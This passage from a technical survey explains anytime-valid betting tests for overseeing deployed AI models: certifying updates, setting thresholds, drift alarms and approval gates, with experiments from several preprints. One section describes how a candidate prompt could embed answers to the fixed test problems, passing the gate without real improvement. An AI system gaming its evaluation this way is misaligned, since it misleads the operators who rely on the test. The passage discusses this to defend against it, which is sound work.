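Thomas Cover proposed the same construction for investors in 1991. His universal portfolio divides money among all portfolios that keep a constant share in each stock, and it tracks the growth of the best of them without a forecast. The hospital's bet becomes a portfolio if one stock multiplies money by 1 + X and another multiplies it by 1 − X. An investor who keeps a share s in the first multiplies their money by 1 + (2s − 1)X, which is a bet with a stake of 2s − 1. Orabona and Jun (2021), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence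 Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, call the shortfall in log wealth against the best constant stake the gambler's regret. They trace the even mixture back to Ville's thesis of 1939, where it appears as a bet based on Laplace's method of counts. Here that method stakes (a − b)/(n + 2), so the even mixture over −1 to 1 is almost the same as aGRAPA without its limits, with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss added to the record.

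### Certifying where an update changed a model

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), a preprint on model updates, shows how the choice of weights can weaken a test. An update to a language model usually has a declared purpose, such as better answers to medical questions, and an operator may want assurance that other answers stay the same. In the paper, the developer commits to a region of inputs before training, and the update's leakage is the share of decisions that change outside this region. The operator measures leakage by comparing the original and updated models' decisions on the same inputs, so no correct answers are needed. The null hypothesis is that leakage is at or above a tolerance, such as 2%, and a certificate requires enough evidence to reject it.

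After t inputs outside the region, of which S received a different decision, their wealth against a leakage of p is

Mₜ(p) = B(1 + S, 1 + t − S) / [pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ⁻ˢ].

The Beta function B in the numerator is the probability of the observed sequence, averaged uniformly over leakage rates from 0 to 1. The denominator is the probability of the same sequence if the leakage rate is p. If an update changes nothing outside the region, S stays at 0 and the wealth against 2% leakage is 1/[(t + 1) × 0.98ᵗ], which first reaches 20 at t = 451.

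No valid method can certify such an update with many fewer than 149 samples. Suppose a method issues the certificate after n clean samples in a row. An update with 2% leakage produces n clean samples with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the method wrongly certifies it with that probability. To keep this error to 5%, 0.98ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 20/(−ln 0.98) ≈ 148.3, or 149 samples. The match with the 149 pairs in the 60% example is a coincidence. Usama and Qadir obtain the figure from a more general lower bound on the average number of samples, which also covers methods with more complex stopping rules.

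The gap between 149 and 451 clean samples comes from the prior, as Usama and Qadir note, and not from the freedom to stop at any time. An even prior over all leakage rates puts 98% of the money on rates above 2%, and those bets lose when the record is clean. Their second test puts half the money on zero leakage and spreads the rest over nine rates below 2%. Betting only half the money on zero leakage lowers log wealth by ln 2, which takes about 34 more clean samples to recover, but the other nine bets make up part of that, and the test certifies a clean update after 172 samples. In simulations of an update with 1% leakage, the median number of samples needed for certification was 1,070 with this test and 2,340 with the even prior. The even prior's advantage is that it supports certificates at every tolerance at once, whereas the second test works only for a tolerance chosen beforehand.

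Usama and Qadir also simulated updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, so that every certificate was an error. An operator who recomputed a standard fixed-sample bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, after every 5 samples issued a false certificate in 33% of cases. The rate was 0.05% with the even mixture and 3.3% with the second test, both within the 5% limit. The even mixture's rate is one hundredth of the limit, and the operator waits longer for a certificate because the test is this conservative.

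On real models, most ordinary updates would have failed. Usama and Qadir trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. When they used a common, lightweight fine-tuning method to make updates meant for one domain or policy, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. A medical update to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine, but accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, so an accuracy test would have missed the changes. When training also penalized departures from the incumbent's decisions on unlabeled prompts, updates could be certified for 5% leakage with a few hundred to a few thousand samples. The method did not extend to open-ended chat, where processing the unchanged model's prompts in different batches altered the substance of 11–21% of responses.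 A certificate also does not show that an update is good, because beneficial changes outside the region count as leakage too.

### When a mixture is worth its cost

A mixture is conservative when the operator already knows roughly how large the candidate's advantage is. If earlier updates from the same developer won about 60% of disputed cases, a single stake of 0.2 needs 64 fewer pairs than the six-stake mixture. A mixture is also conservative when it gives weight to possibilities that do not matter, as the even prior on leakage does. An operator can make it less conservative by using fewer stakes or giving more weight to the likely ones. With equal weights, the mixture's log wealth falls short of its best stake's by at most 1.10 for three stakes and 1.79 for six, so doubling the number of stakes adds only 0.69 to the maximum shortfall.

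The mixture is the safer choice when the advantage could be anywhere from small to large. A single badly chosen stake can make the test fail outright, as 0.5 does at a win rate of 60%, while a mixture that includes a suitable stake reduces wealth by at most a known factor compared with betting that stake alone. This argument is about how wealth grows over a long trial. The chance of approval within a fixed number of cases also depends on luck in the order of wins and losses.

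The evidence is less clear on whether mixtures or learned stakes work better. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas preferred heuristic rules, according to Orabona and Jun, because methods built on regret bounds tend to have loose constants and perform worse in practice. Orabona and Jun argue the opposite and call the heuristics a step back. In their numerical tests, intervals based on the universal portfolio matched or beat earlier ones. However, a learned stake can be faster to compute. One of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's explicit rules performed about as well as a mixture and ran more than 500 times faster.

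Yin and colleagues compared aGRAPA with an equal mixture of the stakes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in ten settings with real language models. The gambler bet that further rounds of self-improvement would each add less than one percentage point. aGRAPA raised the alarm earlier in seven settings, by up to four rounds, and in the same round in the other three. This modestly favors the learned stake when each round brings 100 or 200 results, enough for a usable estimate after one round. A hospital that sees eight disputed cases per hundred X-rays has much less data to learn from at the start, so the mixture's fixed penalty is easier to accept there.

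A mixture of constant stakes does not protect against a change in the candidate's advantage, however many stakes it contains. In the example where the candidate won 40% of the first 200 disputed cases, even the account with a stake of 0.1 would have fallen to about 0.007 of its starting money. The mixture would still grow about as fast as its best component, but that component would need more than 500 further pairs at a 60% win rate to reach the threshold.

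## Watching and adjusting a model already in use

An operator has to keep checking a model once it is in use, and can sometimes adjust it without replacing it, for instance by changing the score at which it flags an X-ray. Betting tests can help with both, but the operator first has to decide which claim the evidence must overturn.

### Alarms and certificates

The hospital can test the incumbent against its 12% ceiling with an alarm or a certificate. The alarm is the withdrawal test from earlier, in which the gambler bets on errors against the null hypothesis that the error rate is at or below 12%. The certificate uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the rate is at or above 12%, so the gambler bets on correct answers. Each reading then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(0.12 − Z), where Z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

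With a threshold of 20, the alarm has at most a 5% chance of ever going off for a sound model, but nothing limits how long a harmful model stays in use before the alarm goes off. The certificate has at most a 5% chance of ever being issued for a model whose error rate is too high, but it may take a long time to be issued for a sound model.

Suppose the true error rate is 10.5%, the rate in the hospital's 1,000 X-rays. Certifying the model would then take about 2,700 X-rays on average, even with the best constant stake. The alarm needs about 750 X-rays if the true rate is 15%, and about 116 if it is 20%. After the first 100 X-rays, both tests are usually still inconclusive. On the same evidence, a hospital that relies on the alarm then keeps using the model, while one that requires a certificate keeps it out of use. The choice therefore depends on which default does less damage. An operator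 can also use both, requiring a certificate before the model goes into use and running an alarm afterward.

### Certifying a threshold

Suppose the hospital's model scores each X-ray from 0 to 1 and flags those that score at or above a threshold. A threshold of 0 flags every X-ray, so it misses no collapsed lungs but doesn't help doctors. A higher threshold flags fewer healthy patients but misses more collapsed lungs. The hospital wants the highest threshold at which the model misses a collapsed lung on at most 1% of all X-rays.

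Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, handle this kind of problem by running a separate certificate test for every threshold. For a threshold c and a risk limit θ, here 0.01, the wealth is

Wₜ(c) = Wₜ₋₁(c) × (1 + λₜ(θ − Lₜ(c))),

where Lₜ(c) is 1 if the model would have missed a collapsed lung on case t at threshold c, and 0 otherwise. One label from the radiologist updates every process, because the hospital can work out what the model would have done at each threshold.

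The hospital starts at 0, which is safe by construction, and moves up as long as every threshold on the way has a wealth of at least 20. It does not need to divide the 5% error limit among the 20 thresholds, which would raise the required wealth to 400, because the risk can only rise with the threshold. Suppose 0.30 is the highest safe threshold on the hospital's list and 0.35 is the next one up. To reach any unsafe threshold, the hospital has to pass 0.35, so the wealth at 0.35 must have reached 20. The null hypothesis is true at 0.35, so by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most 5%, however many other unsafe thresholds there are.

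The hospital would still have to flag every X-ray until it has its first useful threshold. Even if a threshold produces no misses, its wealth can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.99 per X-ray, so reaching 20 takes at least 299 X-rays.

The guarantee also requires the X-rays to be independent draws from one distribution. Each threshold's risk is then fixed, so a safe threshold remains safe.

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in the preprint *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, replace the wealth processes with a formula under the same assumption. Conformal prediction, the standard way to calibrate such thresholds, limits the error rate only on average over possible calibration datasets. Hultberg and colleagues calculate that, with 500 calibration cases and a 10% limit, there is a 48% chance of drawing a dataset that leaves the true error rate above 10%. They instead choose the threshold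 at which the observed risk is below the limit by a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. For a 10% limit and a 5% chance of ever exceeding it, their formula requires an observed risk of at most about 6.5% after 1,000 cases and 8.8% after 10,000. They prove that no margin of this kind can shrink at a faster rate and still hold at all times.

### Buying labels selectively

A radiologist's time is expensive, so the hospital may want labels for only some of the X-rays. If it chose only the hard ones, the error rate among labeled cases would overstate the model's risk. Xu and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. Before seeing the label, the hospital sets a probability q of requesting it, which may depend on the X-ray and on past results. If the hospital requests the label, it divides the loss L by q, so a miss on an X-ray that had a 10% chance of being labeled counts as ten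 misses. Otherwise it records a loss of 0. The expected recorded loss is q × (L/q) + (1 − q) × 0 = L, so the test remains valid.

These large weights force the gambler to bet less. With a risk limit of 1% and a label for every X-ray, the stake λ can be as high as 1.01. If some X-rays have only a 10% chance of a label, the maximum falls to 0.10, because with a larger stake a single miss could make the gambler's wealth negative.

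Xu and colleagues show that, for a fixed label budget, wealth grows fastest by their measure when q is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss given the model's input. An X-ray with a 50% chance of a miss should therefore be labeled about five times as often as one with a 1% chance. The hospital can estimate these chances from the model's scores and use them to predict the loss on every X-ray. Purchased labels then only have to correct the prediction, as human labels corrected the automated grader in Park and colleagues' work. Poor estimates slow the growth of wealth, but the error limit still holds.

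They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each photograph, an existing classifier listed the most probable categories until their probabilities added up to a chosen total. A higher total gives a longer list that is less likely to omit the right answer. The target was to omit it at most 10% of the time, with a 5% chance of ever using a total too low to achieve this. The lowest total that met the target was about 0.835. Each trial ran until the method had collected 3,000 labels. Three of the four labeling strategies collected labels for 30% of the photographs on average, so their trials went through roughly 10,000 photographs each.

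For the same number of labels, the two strategies that favored uncertain photographs came closer to 0.835 than labeling everything or labeling at random. One took its uncertainty estimates directly from the classifier and the other learned to refine them during the trial, but they performed almost equally well. All four strategies used an unsafe setting in fewer than 5% of trials. The photographs came in random order from a fixed collection, so the experiment did not test the method under drift.

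### Alarms when the data change

A certificate based on data from winter patients does not cover patients who arrive in summer. An operator who expects drift can use an alarm instead, because its error limit holds even if the data distribution changes.

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas applied sequential tests to this problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022). Their method monitors the running risk, the average of the model's true risk over all cases so far. This average responds slowly to a change after a long good period. If the hospital's error rate is 10.5% for 1,000 X-rays and then rises to 15%, the running risk takes another 500 X-rays to reach 12%.

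Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the stricter null hypothesis that the expected loss on each case, given everything before it, has never exceeded the risk limit ε. They run one alarm process per threshold, multiplying its wealth by 1 + λ(Z − ε) after each case, and discard the threshold when its wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. The method requires a loss between 0 and 1 and a label after every case, but the data may change over time and depend on one another in any way.

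The false-alarm limit applies to each threshold separately. With 20 thresholds being monitored, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can be well above δ. A threshold that has not raised an alarm is not certified as safe, because there may be too little evidence against it so far. The limit therefore gives no guarantee to an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold has not yet raised an alarm.

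Timans and colleagues measured detection delay, the time from when the true risk passes the limit until the alarm. They set both the risk limit and the false-alarm limit at 10% and repeated each experiment 50 times. In the first, a classifier had to pick out images of a kind it was not trained on, and the share of such images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The second tested a classifier on satellite images from later years than its training data, and the third used sensor records from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. For comparison, they tried a simple rule that raises an alarm when the observed average loss passes 10%. The table gives average delays in steps, with one label per step.

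| Data | Betting test, all past data | Betting test, last 50 steps | Simple average, last 50 steps | Thresholds where the simple average exceeded the false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 563 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images | 262 | 239 | 101 | 6% |
| Ship turbine | 1,416 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these settings. The limit allowed 10%, so the test was slower than it had to be. The simple average was much faster but often unreliable. Collecting ten labels per step cut the betting test's delay on the unfamiliar images from 349 steps to 176, but increased the number of labels needed from 349 to about 1,760.

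Using only recent data shortened the delays, especially for the turbine, but Timans and colleagues warn that it makes false alarms more likely. Setting the stake from recent results does not weaken the guarantee on false alarms, because the stake still depends only on the past. But if the operator also drops old bets from the wealth, the test in effect restarts at every step, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm over the model's lifetime.

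### Restarting after a long good period

A gambler who bets on errors loses money while the model is sound, and has to win it back before the alarm can go off. Suppose the hospital's gambler uses a stake of about 0.28, the best constant stake for detecting an error rate of 15%. Each error multiplies the wealth by 1.25, and each correct reading multiplies it by 0.966. While the true error rate is 10.5%, the log wealth falls by about 0.0076 per X-ray, so after 1,000 X-rays the wealth is about 0.0005.

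If the error rate then rises to 15%, the log wealth grows by about 0.0040 per X-ray. The alarm takes about 2,660 more X-rays on average, compared with 750 for a gambler who starts at the change. If the rise comes after 5,000 good X-rays, the wait is about 10,300. Timans and colleagues derive the same pattern for a single change and a small fixed stake. The worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of the good period and shrinks as the violation becomes more severe.

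A gambler who learns the stake loses less money. But a stake fitted to the whole record recovers slowly after a change, as it did for the candidate whose win rate rose. In the 1,000-case example, the gambler does not bet again for about 500 more X-rays.

The hospital can avoid both problems by restarting the gambler with a wealth of 1 after every 1,000 X-rays. Each new gambler has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of periods, as it does with the number of candidates, and may reach certainty if the monitoring never ends. The hospital therefore limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of one over the model's lifetime. On average, the first false alarm comes in the twentieth period or later, after at least 19,000 X-rays.

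Scheduled restarts can still miss a change that comes near the end of a period. A more responsive test, called an e-detector, starts a new gambler before every X-ray and adds up their wealth. While the model is sound, each new gambler adds 1 to the expected total and betting does not increase it, so the expected total after t X-rays is at most t. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 20,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20,000 X-rays.

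An operator can also restart and keep a lifetime limit by giving each new gambler a smaller share of it. The preprint *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses shares proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum is finite, so the operator can scale them to total 5%. The first gambler then needs a wealth of about 33 to raise the alarm, but the twentieth needs about 13,160. At an error rate of 15%, the twentieth would take about 2,380 X-rays on average to get there. A hospital that restarted every 1,000 X-rays would usually replace this gambler before it could raise the alarm, so a lifetime limit calls for longer periods between restarts.

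### Deciding which answers a language model may release

Khosravi and Huo developed their method for language models that an organization runs on its own premises and keeps updating. In their main example, a hospital uses such a model to answer clinical questions and can withhold an answer when the model's confidence is low. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations.

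The contract limits the failure rate among released answers, not the rate over all questions. If the model releases answers to 10 of 100 questions and four of them fail, the failure rate is 4% over all questions but 40% among released answers. Khosravi and Huo note that Xu and colleagues' method controls the rate over all questions. They therefore build a test whose wealth changes only with answers that a given threshold would release, rising when such an answer passes the check and falling when it fails.

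The model answers each question several times, and the agreement between its answers measures confidence. The method runs a certificate test for each of 15 confidence thresholds and uses the most permissive one that has passed. Moving up from the strictest threshold, as in the X-ray example, could take a long time because a very strict threshold releases few answers, so evidence builds slowly. Khosravi and Huo instead divide the error limit among the thresholds. In their basic version, half the limit covers false certificates, so with an overall limit of 5%, each threshold needs a wealth of 600.

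The resulting guarantee is weaker than the contract requires. It ensures only that, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers never exceeds the limit plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. The proof also assumes that less confident answers fail more often, and that a safe threshold stays safe until the next restart. Retraining the model while it is in use can break the second assumption. A restart withdraws all certificates, and Khosravi and Huo estimate that replacing them takes 100 to 400 questions.

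They first replayed recorded answers to eight sets of test questions in medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics. The observed failure rate stayed within the limit in all 480 replays. At the limits chosen for the main comparison, the method released 29% to 72% of the answers, depending on the question set. On one set of medical exam questions, the model got 31.5% of the answers wrong. The method released 39.4% of the answers in that set, with a failure rate of 11.4%. But the limit in that comparison was 20%, far above the 5% in the motivating contract. A rival method based on fixed calibration data also never exceeded the limits, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 settings.

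In a second experiment, four models answered 10,300 questions in five settings while Khosravi and Huo kept fine-tuning them on answers that had passed the check. With limits set from 15% to 40%, the method stayed within the limit in all 100 runs and released at least half of the answers. The runs were reshuffled versions of five recorded sequences, so they provide much less evidence than 100 separate deployments would.

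The third experiment reordered two question sets to imitate sudden or hostile changes. Always releasing the answer broke the limit in all 160 runs, and methods that control only long-run averages broke it in more than 130. Khosravi and Huo's method never broke it. They claim in their abstract that it also kept releasing answers in every setting, but in 9 of the 16 orderings it stayed within the limit only by releasing none, which any operator could do without a test.

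### Late and missing labels

The hospital may not learn the correct answer for days or weeks. If the model reads 100 X-rays a day and labels arrive two weeks late, it reads 1,400 more X-rays after a fault appears before the gambler sees any evidence of it. The error limit still holds if the hospital queues the cases, processes them in their original order, and sets each stake using only labels that have already arrived. Processing labels as they arrive would make a sound model look harmful if missed collapsed lungs were discovered sooner than correct readings were confirmed, because those patients return to the hospital.

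Khosravi and Huo's method checks withheld answers as well as released ones because it needs evidence about thresholds more permissive than the current one. If the operator checks only released answers, the method remains valid but can never certify those thresholds, so it stays at the current one. When checks are expensive, the operator can check a random share of all answers. Checking one answer in five raises the upper limit on the expected wait for a certificate by at most a factor of five.

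Missing labels cause more trouble when they depend on the model's own decisions. If the radiologist reviews only the X-rays that the model flags, the record will never contain a collapsed lung that the model missed. Importance weights can't correct this, because the unflagged X-rays have no chance of receiving a label. The hospital has to send at least a small random sample of them for review. It also has to check separately that labels are still arriving, because an alarm that receives no labels stays silent, as it usually does when the model is sound.

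## Testing one proposed update against the current model

A paired approval gate uses the betting test to decide whether one candidate should replace the incumbent.

### The gate step by step

For an error limit α, the operator proceeds as follows.

1. Freeze the candidate and the incumbent. Fix the loss, the way of drawing cases, α, the rule for setting stakes and the maximum number of cases.
2. Start the gambler's wealth at 1.
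3. Set the stake λ from earlier results in this trial, then draw a fresh case.
4. Run both models on the case and compute X, the incumbent's loss minus the candidate's loss.
5. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λX.
6. If the wealth is at least 1/α, approve the candidate. If the trial has reached its maximum number of cases, keep the incumbent. Otherwise, return to step 3.

Wu and colleagues add two safeguards. The operator records each trial before seeing any results, so nobody can quietly rerun a failed or interrupted one. The operator also checks that the model it installs is the one it tested.

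A candidate that hasn't been approved when the test cases run out may still be better than the current model. The operator can extend the trial as long as the wealth continues from its current value, but resetting it to 1 gives the candidate a second chance of false approval. The operator can always abandon a trial early, because doing so can only reduce the number of approvals.

Running both models on every case is quick for X-rays but slow for a coding agent, where one case may be a long attempt to repair a program. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes a gate for changes to an agent's prompts and tools, but Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding runs because it took too long.

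### Why both models read the same cases

Both models tend to fail on blurred or ambiguous X-rays, so their losses are positively correlated. Pairing therefore lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two losses, from about 0.18 to 0.08 in the hospital's example.

Pairing makes the trial much shorter. Suppose the true rates match the hospital's record, so the candidate has a one-point advantage. With the best constant stake, the paired gate needs about 4,800 X-rays on average. A gate that compared the models on different patients would need about 10,800 comparisons, each using two X-rays.

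Pairing does not make successive cases independent. The gate doesn't require independence, but its null hypothesis is that, whatever has happened so far, the candidate has no expected advantage on the next case. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a preprint on certifying the reliability of agents, points out that such a null hypothesis is stricter than one about each case alone.

For example, suppose a technician picks one of two scanner settings at random before the trial. The candidate wins 75% of the disputed cases with one setting and 25% with the other. Averaged over the two settings, it has a 50% chance of winning each disputed case, so it is no better than the current model. But if the setting favors the candidate, a gambler who stakes 0.5 is certain to reach 20 eventually, so the chance of approval is at least 50%. That approval would be correct for the chosen setting but not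 for the average over both.

### Tolerating a small loss

An operator may be willing to adopt a candidate that is slightly worse if it is cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a preprint on evaluating prediction models, describes the noninferiority test for this purpose. The operator fixes a margin ε in advance, and the null hypothesis becomes that the candidate is worse by at least ε. In the betting version, each case multiplies the wealth by

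1 + λ(X + ε).

Ties now raise the wealth slightly, because frequent agreement is evidence against a large difference. With a margin of one percentage point and the hospital's 8% rate of disagreement, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent needs about 4,800 X-rays on average to pass. A candidate that is one point better needs about 1,200, a quarter of the number it needs to pass the gate for improvements.

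Tolerating a loss at each update can lead to bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate. Ten updates that each lose half a point would all satisfy a one-point margin, but together they would lose five points. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, distinguish a test against the original model from one against the most recently approved model. The first stops a series of updates from drifting below the original, but it would allow a later model to lose the gains made by earlier updates.

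The choice of margin is also hard to defend. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) proposes using e-values to report a margin that the data support, instead of requiring one in advance. The hospital could run a separate wealth process for each of several margins and check them from the largest margin down, stopping at the first whose wealth has not reached 20. A single 5% limit covers the whole list, for the same reason it covered the list of X-ray thresholds.

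If switching models is expensive, the hospital might instead use the margin to require an improvement of at least half a percentage point, with the factor 1 + λ(X − 0.005). Each tie then slightly reduces the wealth.

### Testing a planned correction to predicted probabilities

Sometimes the candidate is the incumbent with a correction for an expected change. Suppose the hospital begins to admit patients from a trauma center, and its doctors expect a collapsed lung in 20% of the X-rays for which the incumbent predicts 10%. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, multiplies the wealth by the corrected model's probability for the actual outcome divided by the incumbent's. A collapsed lung doubles the wealth, and an X-ray without one multiplies it by 0.8/0.9. If the incumbent's 10% is right, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1. The operator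 has to fix the correction before seeing the outcomes used to confirm it.

The null hypothesis here is that the incumbent's probabilities are exactly right, which is narrower than the claim that the correction is no better. If the true rate is 14%, both models are wrong, and the incumbent is slightly better by the logarithmic score, which averages the log of the probability given to each outcome. With no sample limit, the wealth would still reach 20 about 70% of the time. Choi proves that the error limit also holds in some cases where the incumbent is wrong, but in this example those are only true rates below 10%. The preprint has a single author and tests the method only on synthetic data.

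### PACE on small language models

The most direct experiment on the paired gate is in PACE, the preprint by ZayxShawn that also measured the simple rule of adopting any candidate with a higher score. Its gate skips ties, stakes 0.5 on each disputed problem and approves a candidate when the wealth reaches 20. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and each round a separate language model proposed one change to the agent's prompt. The gate and the simple rule used the same 40 development problems, and the 120 separate problems again served only as an audit.

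In the main experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt so that removing it would bring a large gain. In a second experiment, there was no such gain, and the agents' answers varied at random. The table compares the two rules. The planted-gain figures are averages over five runs, and the other figures are averages over three.

| Experiment | Simple rule: changes adopted per run (share false) | PACE: changes adopted per run (share false) | Simple rule: accuracy change, points | PACE: accuracy change, points |
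|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain, 1.5B | 3.4 (42%) | 1.0 (0%) | +57 | +57 |
| Planted gain, 3B | 3.0 (30%) | 1.0 (0%) | +54 | +74 |
| No planted gain, 0.5B | 20.7 (82%) | 0.3 (33%) | −5 | 0 |
| No planted gain, 1.5B | 15.3 (72%) | 0.3 (33%) | −3 | −1 |
| No planted gain, 3B | 13.3 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In tests with a planted real improvement, PACE adopted that improvement in every run and nothing else. It used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule, for example 1,712 instead of 2,080 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because it stopped each comparison once it had enough evidence. Its 20-point lead with the larger model is less certain because the simple rule's results with that model varied widely between runs.

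PACE made errors when there was no planted gain. The two smaller models each averaged 0.3 adopted changes over three runs, which means one change each, and the 33% figure suggests that the audit labeled both changes false. The audit used the agents' most likely answers instead of randomly sampled ones, so its labels describe a slightly different way of running the agent.

A paired test with a fixed sample size did as well as PACE in the planted-gain runs. The accuracy results therefore support pairing and a strict threshold, while the main evidence for betting is that it needed fewer evaluations.

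The planted gain was also unusually easy to detect. At a stake of 0.5, a candidate must at some point be at least eight problems ahead to reach the threshold of 20. If each of the 40 problems counts once, that is a lead of 20 percentage points, far less than the true gain of 57 points. ZayxShawn also ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a milder handicap, which left about 18 points to gain, or roughly seven problems in 40. PACE gained 14 points on average with no false approvals. The simple rule gained all 18 points, but 17% of the changes it adopted were harmful.

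ZayxShawn then varied the error limit from 1% to 10% and the number of development problems from 20 to 80. PACE found the planted improvement at every setting. A variant designed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of approvals that are false, missed it at the 1% level and captured only 41 points of the gain with 20 problems. ZayxShawn concluded that a correction across candidates was unnecessary and too cautious. That conclusion is based on one correction method and three runs per setting. Without such a correction, nothing limits the chance of a false approval over the whole run.

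### Fine-tuned models with smaller gains

In the preprint *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed-size paired gate on language models that choose among listed options, such as the topic of a message. After fine-tuning a model on a new kind of data, they compared it with its predecessor on 80 held-out items. They accepted the update if a one-sided test of wins against losses gave a p-value below 0.10 and observed accuracy on earlier kinds of data fell by at most five points. The five-point allowance resembles a noninferiority margin, but it applies only to observed accuracy, so it does not limit the chance of accepting an update whose true accuracy fell by more. The gate could test two versions of each update, one saved halfway through training, so the chance of accepting a useless update could reach 20%.

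Two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, each went through three real changes in the data and one control stage in which the data stayed the same. The gate refused the control update for both models in all three runs. It accepted every useful update to the smaller model, which brought gains of 11 to 33 points on the 80 items. It refused the larger model's update for financial news in all three runs, because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points on 80 items were too small to meet the required p-value. Methods that always updated reached 68.7–73.0% accuracy on that task, compared with 65.9% for the gated model. The gated model also finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind them on average across all tasks, although Saeed and colleagues found none of these overall differences statistically significant.

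### When candidates learn from the test problems

PACE tests candidates on the same 40 problems in every round. Ville's inequality applies to a candidate only if the next disputed problem is no more likely to be a win than a loss, given everything that shaped the candidate. This condition can fail when results on the 40 problems influence later proposals. In an extreme case, a proposed prompt could contain the answers to eight problems that the incumbent failed. It would win all eight and bring the wealth to 25.6, even if its accuracy on other problems were unchanged. Freezing the prompt before the test would not help, because the prompt would already contain the answers.

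Ordinary trial and error can have the same effect, though a weaker one, if the proposer keeps returning to ideas that did well on those problems. Reuse can also harm good candidates, because an incumbent adopted partly through luck on the 40 problems will look better on them than it is, and an equally good successor will tend to lose the comparison. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem does not cover this feedback and leaves its effect to experiments. The audit problems were separate, so the low rate of false approvals is evidence that the feedback did little damage in these runs, although a proposer that searched harder for weaknesses in the test could cause more.

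The cleanest remedy is to test every candidate on new cases, as the hospital can do with each day's X-rays. Where labels are scarce, Feng and colleagues limit what the developer learns from the test set to whether each candidate passed. The developer's second candidate can depend only on whether the first one passed, so there are two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and 2ᵀ − 1 possible candidates in total over T rounds. In principle, the developer could have written down all of them before anyone used the test data. An ordinary test is therefore valid for each, and dividing the error limit among all of them keeps the overall error within that limit whichever path the developer takes.

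With this protection, the evidence required for approval grows quickly with the number of rounds. Three rounds require a correction for seven candidates, but 20 rounds require a correction for more than a million. At a stake of 0.5, a candidate would then need 42 straight wins, which is impossible with PACE's 40 problems. Feng and colleagues reduce the evidence required by passing an approved candidate's share of the error limit to later candidates and by accounting for how similar successive models are. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more good updates than the standard correction while keeping the error rate within its limit.

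### Fresh draws from a fixed pool

Wu and colleagues prove that an operator can reuse a fixed pool of test items if each trial makes a new random draw from it. Once the developer has frozen the candidate, the difference between the two models on each item is fixed, even if nobody has computed it yet. If the operator draws items uniformly and returns each one to the pool afterward, the expected difference on a new draw therefore equals the pool's average, whatever the developer learned from earlier draws.

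The argument fails if the developer chooses the candidate after seeing which items the trial drew, or if the operator discards items because of their results. It also does not apply to a recount of an old sample, even if the items originally came from the pool at random.

The resulting certificate applies only to the pool. A prompt containing the answers to eight of PACE's 40 problems would be more accurate on those 40, so approving it would not count as an error. Random sampling from such a small pool would also be of little use, because the operator could score all 40 problems and learn the average exactly, at least if the agent answers each problem the same way every time.

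Wu and colleagues used a much larger pool of 49,968 images in the experiment where a second candidate's apparent gain vanished. The first candidate, trained at a lower learning rate, had a real advantage. In a test with a fixed sample size of 25,000 random draws, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954. They adopted the candidate, with an estimated gain of 11.9 points. Its gain was 12.0 points on 12,804 separate images not used in the decision, so in this case the result carried over to images outside the pool. The second candidate, which the gate refused, was only 0.04 points better than its parent on the separate images.

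### Certifying a checkpoint or a training procedure

When the hospital tests a retrained model, it tests one checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. The uncertainty comes from which patients appear in the trial. Approval does not show that retraining in the same way next month will produce another improvement. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples, so the same procedure can produce a poor checkpoint the next time.

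To certify the procedure, Wu and colleagues require each observation to compare the scores of two newly trained models, one from the current procedure and one from the proposed one, using the same data and scoring rules. The certificate applies to the average score over repeated training runs, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular run will yield a better model.

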